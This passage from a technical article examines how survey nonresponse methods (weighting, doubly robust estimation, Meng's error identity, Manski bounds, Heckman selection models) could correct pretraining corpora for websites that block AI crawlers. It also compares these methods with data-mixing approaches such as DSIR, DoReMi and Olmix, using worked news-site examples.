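The methods so far correct for who remains. Statisticians can also build a model m(x) that predicts y from the auxiliary information, and use it to fill in the population. Doubly robust estimation combines the two:

estimate = (1/N) × [Σ m(xᵢ) over all sites + Σ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / p(xᵢ) over remaining sites]

The first sum uses predictions for every site. The second estimates how far off those predictions are, using errors on the remaining sites weighted by inverse propensity. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of articles across 1,000 sites contain original reporting. If the weighted errors on the remaining sites add up to 50, the correction is 50/1,000, or five percentage points, and the estimate becomes 45%.

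If the text is missing at random, only one of the two models has to be correct. The second sum corrects the predictions on average if the propensities are right, however poor the predictions are. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero, so mistakes in the propensities don't bias the estimate.

This protection is hard to carry over to training. Dagdoug and Haziza point out that a doubly robust estimate needs a separate construction for each outcome, but agencies want one set of weights for all outcomes. A developer would have to predict how a model would perform on text that nobody has supplied, and update the prediction as the model learned. Doubly robust estimation is better suited to measuring a property of the original corpus, such as its share of original reporting.

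| Method | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Weighting classes | The class of every site, including withdrawn ones |
| Propensity model | Several characteristics of every site, including withdrawn ones |
| Post-stratification | Characteristics of remaining sites, and a population total for every combination |
| Raking | Characteristics of remaining sites, and a population total for each characteristic |
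| Calibration | The same as for raking, but the totals can also be quantities such as pages |
| Doubly robust estimation | Characteristics of the whole population, plus models of both propensity and outcome |

### From a weighted mean to a training loss

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each token in a document. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur, and training adjusts the model to reduce the mean loss across documents. That mean is a population mean like any other, with the loss on a document in place of y. If some documents have withdrawn, the developer can weight the loss on the others:

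weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × loss on document i, over the n remaining documents

Kimura and Hino's *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives a 2004 theorem by the computer scientist Bianca Zadrozny that covers this case. The weight for an example with characteristics x is P(s = 1)/P(s = 1 | x), where s = 1 means the example is in the training data. Selection multiplies the share of examples with characteristics x by P(s = 1 | x)/P(s = 1), and the weight is the reciprocal of that factor. The expected weighted loss on the selected examples therefore equals the expected unweighted loss on the whole population. The numerator is the same for every example and only keeps the average weight at one.

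Zadrozny's theorem concerns models that predict a label from an input, and it assumes that selection does not depend on the label once the input is known. In pretraining, the input would be a site's characteristics, such as its language and topic, and the label would be its text. The assumption would then be that the text is missing at random.

The developer can compute the weights once because they depend only on which sites remain, even though the loss on each document changes throughout training. The developer can then multiply each document's loss by its weight, or sample documents in proportion to their weights. On average, both methods change the model's updates in the same way, although weighting may have a less simple effect on a large neural network than on a mean.

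Kimura and Hino also note that these weights can make training unstable. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between zero and one, which improves stability but introduces some bias. With a power of one half, a weight of 2.50 becomes 1.58.

### Reweighting the news sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report enough data for a simple calculation with two weighting classes. They found a valid robots.txt file on 3,179 reputable outlets and 493 misinformation sites. Of these, 1,908 reputable outlets and 45 misinformation sites completely disallow at least one AI crawler. Suppose those sites withdraw and the others stay, including a few that block crawlers from only some of their pages.

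| | Reputable | Misinformation | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites with robots.txt | 3,179 | 493 | 13.4% |
| Remaining sites | 1,271 | 448 | 26.1% |
| Response propensity | 0.40 | 0.91 | |
| Weight | 2.50 | 1.10 | |
| Weighted total | 3,179 | 493 | 13.4% |

Withdrawal nearly doubles the misinformation share, and the weights return it to its original level. Each remaining reputable outlet represents itself and one and a half missing ones. To use the weights in a training loss, we can multiply both by the overall share of sites that remain, 0.47, so that they average one. The weights become 1.17 for reputable outlets and 0.52 for misinformation sites, so the correction also roughly halves the training on each misinformation site.

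Unequal weights cost some precision, because the estimate then depends more heavily on some sites than on others. The usual measure is the effective sample size proposed by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the news sites, the effective sample size is 3,672² / 8,494, or about 1,587. The 1,719 weighted sites are as informative about a mean as 1,587 equally weighted ones, a loss of less than 8%. A few extreme weights can cause a much larger loss. If 99 sites have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. Agencies often cap the largest weights for this reason.

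Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, not the bias that remains because the missing sites differ in ways the weights ignore. Kawano and colleagues describe another version, due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, that includes such bias. If 3 million people out of 300 million respond, and the correlation between responding and the outcome is just 0.005, their unweighted mean is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. The figure of 1,587 is therefore reassuring only if the remaining reputable outlets resemble the ones that left.

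The example also simplifies by counting sites instead of tokens. If the withdrawn reputable outlets had on average twice as much text as the remaining ones, restoring reputable outlets' share of tokens would require a weight of 4.0 instead of 2.5.

The 13.4% describes Media Bias/Fact Check's list, not how much online news is misinformation. It also depends on which sites we include. Another 120 reputable outlets and 179 misinformation sites were working but had no valid robots.txt file. If we count them all as open to crawlers, the misinformation share rises from 16.9% to 31.1%, and the weights become 2.37 and 1.07.

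Counting a site as fully withdrawn when it blocks any one crawler exaggerates the loss for most developers. In May 2025, 48.3% of reputable outlets and 3.1% of misinformation sites disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. If we apply those rates to the same 3,672 sites, the misinformation share would rise to about 22.5% for a developer who relies on Common Crawl, and reputable outlets would need a weight of 1.93.

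### Proposals to use survey methods on training data

Survey researchers have already argued for using their methods in machine learning, but mainly for data other than pretraining text. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) is about labels, the judgements people make when they mark a post as offensive or choose the better of two answers. Labelers are not a random sample of the public. If the characteristics that lead people to do this work also affect their judgements, a model trained on their labels will learn a skewed view.

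The paper suggests three remedies. Developers could recruit a wider range of labelers, or use better instructions and training to reduce the influence of labelers' personal characteristics on the labels. They could also weight the labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. The paper leaves this weighting for future work to test, and does not propose weighting web text. It warns that weighting the labels can succeed only if developers record the characteristics that matter.

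Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea the following year in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the others to find a tweet offensive. A representative dataset had six labels from each group for each of 3,000 tweets. They then deleted three of the more sensitive group's six labels for each tweet. Post-stratification gave each remaining label from that group twice the weight of a label from the other group, and the researchers applied this weight by duplicating the remaining labels.

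The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. With the unbalanced labels, the more the groups differed, the further its predicted probabilities of offensiveness were from the true share of people who would object. Duplication reduced this error to about the level seen with representative data. It barely changed accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, which the imbalance had hardly affected. For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication did not clearly help overall, though there were signs of improvement on tweets the labelers disagreed about.

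This is direct evidence that survey weights can correct a trained language model, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers deleted labels at random within the sensitive group, so the remaining labels were certain to represent the missing ones. They also knew the population shares exactly. In a keynote, Eckman (2025) said more research was still needed on which population to weight to and how to use weights in model training.

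No published study appears to apply nonresponse weights to sites that have opted out of pretraining. The closest work concerns federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model on private data and send back only the resulting updates. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) covers users who opt out and devices that respond too slowly. The system estimates each user's probability of taking part and selects participating devices in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

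People may opt out because of what is on their devices, so the data may not be missing at random. The method assumes that what is on the devices affects participation through users' satisfaction with the system, which the system measures with occasional prompts. It also requires a characteristic, such as processor speed, that is related to satisfaction but does not itself affect who takes part.

In simulations of a simple classification task, opting out reduced accuracy, and adding more users did not help. With the weights, accuracy approached that of a model trained on everyone's data as the number of users grew. Goetze and colleagues expect the approach to work for generative models too, but did not test it on one. The approach also relies on details that every user provides at sign-up, including those who later opt out. A developer has no such details for a site that has always blocked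 its crawler.

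## The case that weights cannot recover what left

In the news example, weighting restored the original share of misinformation because Media Bias/Fact Check had rated both the withdrawn and the remaining sites. Most properties of a text have no such rating. Critics of weighting argue that, for these properties, a developer cannot infer from the remaining sites what the withdrawn ones contained.

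### Different truths that fit the same data

In that example, 1,271 of the 3,179 reputable outlets remain and 1,908 have gone. If a developer reads the remaining outlets and finds that 30% of them, about 381, favour a certain policy, the weighted share within the group is also 30%, because each outlet has the same weight, 2.50.

That is correct if 30% of the missing outlets favour the policy too. If 60% of them do, the true share is 48%. The remaining text and the site counts are the same in both cases, so the true share cannot be calculated from them alone. Statisticians say such a share is not identified.

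The data do set limits. If none of the missing outlets favour the policy, the share in the whole group is 381 out of 3,179, or 12%. If all of them do, it is 2,289 out of 3,179, or 72%. The economist Charles Manski has worked on worst-case bounds of this kind since the late 1980s. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, start from this equation:

share = (share among respondents × response rate) + (share among nonrespondents × nonresponse rate)

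A survey can estimate everything on the right except the share among nonrespondents, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The interval is therefore as wide as the nonresponse rate, here 60 points. A larger group of outlets with the same nonresponse rate would have an equally wide interval.

Sorting the outlets into finer classes does not help either. Each country or size of outlet would have its own interval, and the intervals would average to the same 12% to 72%. Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" to a pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents' preferences. Their example is a *New York Times* poll from summer 2024 that reached about 1.4% of the voters it tried to contact. Donald Trump had 54.4% of the respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the other voters, Dominitz and Manski's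 best estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

Few people would take the extremes seriously, since 1,908 news outlets are unlikely to agree on a policy. The bounds are useful because they show how much an estimate depends on assumptions, which grows with the amount of missing data. FineWeb-Edu lost 8% of its tokens when Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out. If 30% of the remaining tokens had some property, the original share would be between 27.6%, if none of the removed tokens had it, and 35.6%, if all of them did.

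### When every site of a kind leaves

Of the 47 sites in Lawenda's Slovak sample that use Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file, 46 are missing from Common Crawl's list. The one that remains would need a weight of 47. If it left too, the developer would have no site of this kind to weight. This failure of overlap can happen even if the sites' reasons for leaving are unrelated to their content.

No weight can make up for a response propensity of zero. *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples* (Bradley, 2023) describes this problem in an opt-in survey, where people who do not belong to the online panel have no chance of taking part.

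A propensity model can hide the complete loss of a group. Suppose every Hungarian investigative site leaves, but most other Hungarian sites and most investigative sites in other languages stay. A logistic regression that estimates the effects of language and topic separately will give Hungarian investigative sites a moderate propensity to stay, because it has no term for the combination. Raking can still match the totals for Hungarian sites and for investigative sites, but only by giving more weight to other Hungarian sites, such as shops, and to investigative sites in other languages, such as German.

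Statisticians often merge an empty class with a similar one. This gives them a usable weight, but they then have to assume that the sites in the similar class resemble the missing ones.

Unlike nonignorable nonresponse, a failure of overlap can sometimes be detected, because a developer whose sampling frame includes the withdrawn sites can look for classes in which no sites remain. How much the failure matters depends on what the developer wants from the corpus. If the lost class made up 2% of sites and the other gaps were missing at random, the share of sites with any given property would be uncertain by only two percentage points. But a fact or dialect found only on the lost sites would be missing from the corpus.

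### Meng's error identity

Worst-case bounds allow for any pattern of withdrawal. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) shows how the error depends on the actual pattern.

Let r be 1 for a site that remains and 0 for one that has left, let y be the property of interest, and let f be the share of sites that remain. The mean of y among the remaining sites equals the population mean of r × y divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of y leaves the covariance of r and y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of r is √(f(1 − f)), so

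error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly whether a site remains is correlated with whether it has the property. The middle term depends on the share of sites missing and is zero when every site remains. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the property across all the sites. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however the developer collected the data.

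Suppose 20% of all sites have some trait, so σ = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and suppose the correlation is 0.05. The table compares a loss of 8%, as in FineWeb-Edu, with a loss of 60%, as among the reputable outlets.

| | 8% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ρ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| √((1 − f)/f) | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Effective sample size | 4,600 | 267 |
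| Sites with the trait that remain | 94.7% | 44.9% |
| Sites without the trait that remain | 91.3% | 38.8% |

The last two rows show what a correlation of 0.05 means in practice, but the correlation can be much higher. In the news example, 91% of misinformation sites remain but 40% of reputable outlets do, which gives a correlation of 0.35. Weighting removes the resulting error because the developer has the labels. For a property without labels, the developer cannot estimate the correlation from the corpus, since r is 1 for every site in it.

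The effective sample size here is Meng's, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For a large population, it hardly depends on the number of sites. If 18 million of 45 million sites remained, their mean would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 267. A conventional 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.02 points either side of the estimate, which is 2.4 points too high. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox", because a larger dataset makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

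Weights change two of the three terms. The correlation is now between y and the product of r and the site's weight. The middle term becomes √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of the remaining sites' weights divided by their mean. Unequal weights always increase this term, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by enough to compensate.

For the news sites, weights of 2.50 and 1.10 raise the middle term by 7.5%, so they need to cut the correlation by only about 7% to break even. Even a partial correction can help, because the effective sample size depends on the square of the correlation. Meng calculates that lowering the correlation by 20% raises the effective sample size by more than half. But he thinks weights are very unlikely to make a large dataset as reliable as a random sample of the same size, because the propensities behind them are estimates.

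### Large surveys that weighting did not fix

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check weighted estimates against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 responses per wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

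By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The Axios-Ipsos estimate was 4.2 points off, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

The agencies had weighted all three surveys. In one Household Pulse wave from March, people with no more than a high school education made up 14% of respondents before weighting and 39% afterwards, which matches their share of the population. The Census Bureau also weighted on race, age, sex and state, yet the survey's vaccination estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Vaccinated people were apparently more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. Bradley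 and colleagues suggest that political party and rural residence may explain part of the difference. Household Pulse had no question about party, and the Census Bureau did not weight on location within a state.

They also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to imitate the Facebook survey's weights. Its overestimate grew by one point, to about two points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points at the time. Most of the difference between the surveys therefore came from who had answered. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

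German surveys had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 of them with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The estimates differed significantly from the official rate in 29 surveys, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied in defense of the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination but dispute that the data defect correlation is a good general measure of a survey's quality. They designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, and a steady bias has little effect on either.

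To test this, Reinhart and Tibshirani ranked the states by the survey's vaccination rates and compared the result with the CDC's ranking. An earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' paper had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, less than one person per state. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states as accurately as the survey did. The survey's ranking improved during the spring while the data defect correlation was rising. They show with a simple model that the correlation can rise just because more people get vaccinated, even if nobody becomes more or less likely to respond.

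They also argue that the measure does not separate selection from inaccurate answers. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated may have found the second question easier to answer honestly.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) support the first part of the reply in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. They found that the American Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 15 for the vaccination rate, but 10,113 for its weekly change. In India, the survey overestimated the rate by 25 to 45 percentage points but tracked changes much better.

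This is less helpful for a training corpus, because nonresponse weights are meant to restore a level, such as the share of text that is original reporting. A developer who gets the trend in that share right but the level wrong will still train on the wrong mixture. The point about inaccurate answers also matters less, since a developer can read the text, though a program that labels it may make mistakes.

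The vaccination surveys make the danger look greater than it is for most corpora, because they reached so little of the population. For the American Facebook survey, Yang and colleagues report typical values of 0.0079 for the correlation, 34 for the middle term and 0.49 for the standard deviation, which multiply to an error of about 13 points. When a corpus has lost 8% of its text, the middle term is 0.29, so the same correlation would cause an error of about a tenth of a point.

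### How weighting can increase the bias

Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, argues that weighting can make the error worse, not just leave it in place. He imagines a survey that should have reached ten young white working-class men but reached only five. Standard weighting counts each of the five twice. If they answered because they care more about politics than their peers, and their views differ as a result, weighting doubles the influence of people who don't represent their group.

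The same thing can happen with the news sites. Suppose 30% of all reputable outlets mostly rewrite agency copy, but outlets with their own reporters are more likely to block crawlers, so the share rises to 60% among the reputable outlets that remain. Suppose also that 20% of misinformation sites mostly rewrite agency copy, both among those that stay and among those that leave.

| | Share that mostly rewrites agency copy |
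|---|---|
| All 3,672 sites | 28.7% |
| Remaining sites, unweighted | 49.6% |
| Remaining sites, weighted | 54.6% |

The weights still bring the misinformation share back to 13.4%, but they increase the error in the share of rewritten copy from 21 points to 26. The reputable outlets that stayed in the corpus are unrepresentative, and their small share limits their influence until weighting increases it. One set of weights can therefore correct one property of a corpus and distort another, and the developer would notice only the improvement, because only misinformation has labels.

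Bailey also simulated surveys in which unmeasured factors affect both people's opinions and their willingness to respond. The more closely these factors were related, the more biased the results became, and the weighted results were worse than the unweighted ones. The simulations show that weighting can make results worse, but not how often it does. In the example above, if reputable outlets had stayed or left regardless of how they produce their articles, weighting would have removed the error.

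### Methods for nonignorable nonresponse

Statisticians have several methods for data that are not missing at random. Each replaces the missing-at-random assumption with another that the observed data cannot fully test.

A selection model describes withdrawal and content together. In the economist James Heckman's 1979 version, one equation predicts whether a site stays and another predicts the property of interest. Each equation includes an unmeasured part, and the model estimates the correlation between the two. If the correlation is zero, weighting is enough. Otherwise, the model adds a correction term that grows as a site's probability of staying falls. Heckman's version assumes that the unmeasured parts jointly follow a normal distribution. Bailey warns that selection models are often too imprecise to use with ordinary survey data.

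They work better with an instrument, something that affects whether a site stays but has no other connection to its content. Suppose a hosting company randomly sets half its news outlets to allow AI crawlers by default and half to block them. In the first group, 80% remain, and they publish an average of 52 original articles a month. In the second group, 40% remain, with an average of 46. Because the assignment was random, the two full groups should have the same average, so the six-article difference suggests that outlets with less original reporting are more likely to stay.

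Weighting each group back to its original size gives an average of 49 articles. Heckman's correction term is 0.35 when 80% of outlets remain, 0.97 when 40% remain and zero when all remain. The average falls by six articles as the term rises by 0.62, or about 9.7 articles per unit. Extrapolating to a term of zero gives an average of 55.4 articles for all the outlets.

That last step depends on the bell curve. If the average instead changed in a straight line with the share that remains, the answer would be 55.0, which is close. But if only 20% and 10% of the outlets had remained, with averages of 48 and 46, the bell curve would give 56 and the straight line 64. A developer can use the instrument to detect selection, but can learn little from it about outlets that would leave under either default. Real platform defaults are not random, so a developer who used them as instruments would also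 have to assume that customers of different platforms publish similar text.

Survey researchers can include an instrument in a survey's design. Bailey had some randomly chosen respondents opt in before they saw the political questions, and he also asked people how willing they were to discuss politics. On a scale from cold to warm, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' feelings about Barack Obama was 20 points wider among people with a high propensity to respond. Bailey's later paper, *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (2025), uses such instruments to build weights that allow for nonignorable nonresponse.

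A shadow variable is related to the missing content but, among sites with the same content, unrelated to whether they stay. In Goetze and colleagues' federated learning system, the shadow variable is processor speed. For a corpus, it might be membership of a press association. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outlets are members, and the developer can see which of the outlets that stay do original reporting.

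| | All outlets | Remaining, original reporting | Remaining, rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 120 | 80 |
| Non-members | 600 | 60 | 360 |

Let a be the weight for outlets with original reporting and b the weight for the others. If membership itself has no effect on withdrawal, the same two weights must work for both rows:

120a + 80b = 400

60a + 360b = 600

The solution is a = 2.5 and b = 1.25. The 180 remaining outlets with original reporting therefore represent 450, or 45% of the total. Ordinary weighting by membership would give 33%. But if the association had advised its members to block AI crawlers, membership would affect withdrawal directly, and the 45% estimate would be wrong in a way that could not be detected from these four counts.

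Survey agencies record how many calls each person needed before answering, and people who answer late may resemble those who never answer. A developer could ask site owners for permission, then ask again those who did not agree. Suppose 300 outlets with original reporting agree the first time and 210 the second. If the chance of agreeing is the same each time, the second number should equal the first multiplied by the share who refused the first time. That share is 210/300, or 70%, so 30% of those asked agree each time and there are 1,000 such outlets. The developer can repeat the calculation for outlets that rewrite agency copy and compare the totals. The method fails if some owners would never agree, because they do not affect either count.

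Developers can also simulate how the data are generated and selected. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated datasets with observations removed according to an assumed rule. The network learns to infer the original population from what is left. The paper applies this method to a study of COVID-19 antibodies in Munich, where many test results were missing. On simulated versions of the study, the network was more accurate than inverse-propensity weighting, although the weighted estimates left out people without a result. When no results were missing, the two methods did equally well.

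On the real data, the differences were small. In the last round, the network estimated that 11.7% of people had antibodies, while weighting gave 11.2%. Arruda and colleagues also checked whether the real data looked like the simulated data. This check can expose a bad selection rule, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that would produce the same observed data.

Sensitivity analysis does not try to find the right assumption. Instead, it shows how the answer changes under several. For the reputable outlets, of which 30% of the remaining ones favour the policy, a developer could report these ranges:

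| Assumption about the missing outlets | Share of all reputable outlets |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 72% |
| Between 20% and 50% favour the policy | 24% to 42% |
| Their share is within 10 points of the remaining outlets' share | 24% to 36% |
| Their share is up to 10 points higher | 30% to 36% |
| Their share is the same | 30% |

The last row is the assumption behind ordinary weighting, and Dominitz and Manski show that a modest departure from it can change a result. If support for Trump was up to 10 points lower among people who did not answer the *New York Times* poll than among those who did, their estimate falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and he no longer has a clear lead. A range like this reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but a developer still has to choose one set of weights before training.

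### Better auxiliary information

Supporters of weighting reply that many of these failures come from using too little auxiliary information, and that richer information makes it more plausible that the text is missing at random. In the example of rewritten agency copy, suppose the developer also knew how many reputable outlets of each kind there were before any left. The 763 remaining outlets that rewrite copy would each get a weight of 1.25, to represent the original 954, and the 508 with original reporting would each get a weight of 4.38, to represent the original 2,225. The share of rewritten copy would return to 30%. Kish's effective sample size for these outlets would fall from 1,271 to about 924, a reasonable loss for removing a 30-point error.

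In a real example from Yang and colleagues, the Facebook survey underestimated how many American adults were unwilling to be vaccinated. Willingness is closely related to whether someone has already had a dose, and the CDC publishes vaccination figures for the whole population. When Yang and colleagues used these figures as auxiliary information, the median error fell from 13 points to 1, and the effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. They had no official count of unwillingness, so they measured the error against an estimate based on the Axios-Ipsos survey.

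Pollsters have tried something similar with past votes, which predict current preferences better than age or education do. Bailey agrees that this can reduce the bias but doubts that it always removes it. Weighting a 2016 poll on how people voted in 2012 assumes that the Obama voters who answered were typical of all Obama voters. If those who had lost interest in politics were less likely to answer, the poll would still misrepresent the group. Similarly, a corpus could be weighted on what each site published before it withdrew, but this helps only if the sites that left have since changed in the same way as similar sites that stayed.

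## The case for setting the mixture by model performance

Survey weighting starts from a population that the corpus should represent. Most developers who tune their data mixtures have no such population in mind. They want a model that answers questions and writes code well, and they judge a mixture by the model it produces. On this view, matching the web's original proportions has no value in itself. For example, if half of all adult sites dropped out of the corpus, few developers would double the weight of the rest to compensate.

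Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the aim as two nested problems:

θ(k) = the model parameters that minimise the training loss on mixture k

k* = the mixture k that minimises the validation loss of the model θ(k)

Here k lists each domain's share of the training tokens, and the validation loss is the model's loss on a separate set of text. Neither line contains a population share or a response propensity. Solving the first problem for a single mixture takes a whole pretraining run, so developers rely on shortcuts, usually with small "proxy" models that stand in for the large one. They compare the results with two simple rules that require no training runs: equal shares for every domain, or natural proportions, which follow the amount of text in each domain.

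### Resampling towards a chosen target

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method closest to survey weighting, Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR). The developer supplies a large pool of raw text and a smaller sample of the kind of text they want, and DSIR selects similar text from the pool in three steps.

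1. It counts the single words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, and sorts them into 10,000 buckets to keep the list of counts short. Call these counts z.
2. It estimates how common each bucket is in the target and in the raw pool, and gives each document the weight p(z)/q(z). Here p(z) is the probability of the document's counts under the target frequencies, and q(z) is their probability under the pool's.
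3. It draws documents at random, without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

For a general-purpose model, the researchers used Wikipedia and books as the target. The model scored 2% to 2.5% higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than models trained on a random selection or on text from a common quality filter. They also continued training an existing model on text selected for eight specialised tasks. DSIR's selections averaged 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random selection and 83.5 for text that experts had picked. The choice of target had a larger effect, as scores fell by 6% on average when the researchers gave each task the worst of the other tasks' selections.

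Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that DSIR also favours short documents. The logarithm of a document's weight is a sum with one term for every word and word pair:

log weight = Σ log (frequency in target / frequency in pool)

These terms are negative on average in typical text from the pool, so the total falls as a document gets longer. If the average term is −0.05, a 200-term document scores −10 and a 2,000-term document scores −100, even if their vocabulary is equally close to the target. Kim and colleagues had to select about 300 million documents from one web corpus to reach 70 billion tokens, an average of roughly 230 tokens per document.

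Dividing each score by the document's length removed most of this effect. In a model with 1.34 billion parameters, accuracy on the seven benchmarks used as the target rose from 59.4% to 62.9%. But accuracy on four other benchmarks stayed at about 44%, below the 46.0% of a model trained on a random selection. Length therefore explains much of DSIR's weakness on its own target, but not its lower accuracy on the other benchmarks. A developer who used the original score to correct for withdrawal would favour short pages whether or not long ones had been withdrawn.

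### Raising the weight of domains with high excess loss

DoReMi, also from 2023, needs no target text. It first trains a small reference model on an initial mixture, then trains a second small model while adjusting the domain weights. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, give its objective, which in simplified form is

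min over θ, max over w: Σ wᵢ × (loss of θ on domain i − loss of the reference model on domain i)

The difference in brackets is the excess loss per token. Some text, such as a list of phone numbers, is hard for any model to predict, so a high loss alone does not mean that more training would help. A high excess loss means the second model has not yet matched what a model of similar size can do.

Training alternates between the two halves of the formula, updating the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss and multiplying each domain's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its excess loss. For example, if two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, a step size of one multiplies the first weight by 1.65 and the second by 1.11. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.60 and 0.40. DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run and uses the result as the mixture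 for the large model. Yuan and colleagues found that the weights swing sharply during training, so a stable average can take a lot of computation.

All these losses are computed on text the developer still has. If outlets with their own reporters leave the news domain and those that rewrite agency copy stay, the remaining news may be easy to predict. Its excess loss would then be low, and DoReMi would reduce its weight.

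### Learning from many small training runs

RegMix chooses a mixture by predicting the validation loss it will produce. As *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, the developer draws many random mixtures, trains one very small model on each and records its final validation loss. The developer then fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, uses it to score many new candidates, and trains the full model on those with the lowest predicted loss. The usual set-up uses 512 small models and 17 domains of the Pile, an open collection of training text.

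The most recent full account of this approach comes from Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, who developed their method while building Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They train proxies with 30 million parameters and test each on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. The score for a task is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct answer, so lower is better. For each task i, they fit

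predicted score = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

where p is the list of domain shares, and the constant cᵢ and coefficients Aᵢ come from the proxy runs. They then choose the p that minimises

average predicted score + λ × KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R for every domain j

The KL term measures how far the mixture departs from the natural proportions p₀, and λ sets the weight of that term. The constraint limits repetition by allowing at most k passes over any domain j, where Nⱼ is the number of tokens in the domain and R is the number used in the whole run. The researchers set k to 4.

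The KL term is there to limit fitting to noise in the proxy runs, not to make the mixture representative. Without it, the solution had the best predicted scores, but it had partly fitted that noise, and larger models trained on it did worse than those trained with λ at 0.05. Chen, Murray and colleagues also found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains m, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1).

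Real corpora change while developers work on them, and repeating all the runs after every change takes a lot of compute. The main experiment simulates such changes with five updates to a corpus that starts as 24 topics of web text. The researchers add 15 programming languages and six other sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then reformat the scientific papers, remove one of the other sources and split the papers by topic, which leaves 64 domains.

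Their lower-compute method, full mixture reuse, freezes the relative shares of the unaffected domains at each update and treats them as a single block. New proxy runs then set only the block's total share and the shares of the affected domains. The researchers tested the final mixtures by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

| Method | Proxy runs over five updates | Gain over natural proportions |
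|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything each time | 832 | 12.2% |
| Full mixture reuse | 216 | 11.6% |
| Partial reuse, which also recomputes some unaffected domains | 272 | 12.0% |

Full reuse therefore saves 74% of the runs and keeps 95% of the gain. The best mixture from partial reuse needed about 20,000 training steps to match the final score that natural proportions reached after 61,000. It did this by moving only about 13% of the tokens to different domains.

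### When a dataset is removed

Removing a domain leaves the others unaffected, so full reuse keeps their ratios to one another and scales their shares up to total 100%. If a mixture was 20% news, 30% code and 50% other text, removing the news gives 37.5% code and 62.5% other text, with no new proxy runs. A survey agency would do much the same if it dropped its nonrespondents and left everyone else's relative weights unchanged.

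This makes sense for the removals that Chen, Murray and colleagues consider, such as a dataset that turned out to be of little use. But a newspaper archive removed for legal or commercial reasons may have been very useful. In that case, a developer could use partial reuse to recompute the domains most likely to replace it, which would require some extra runs.

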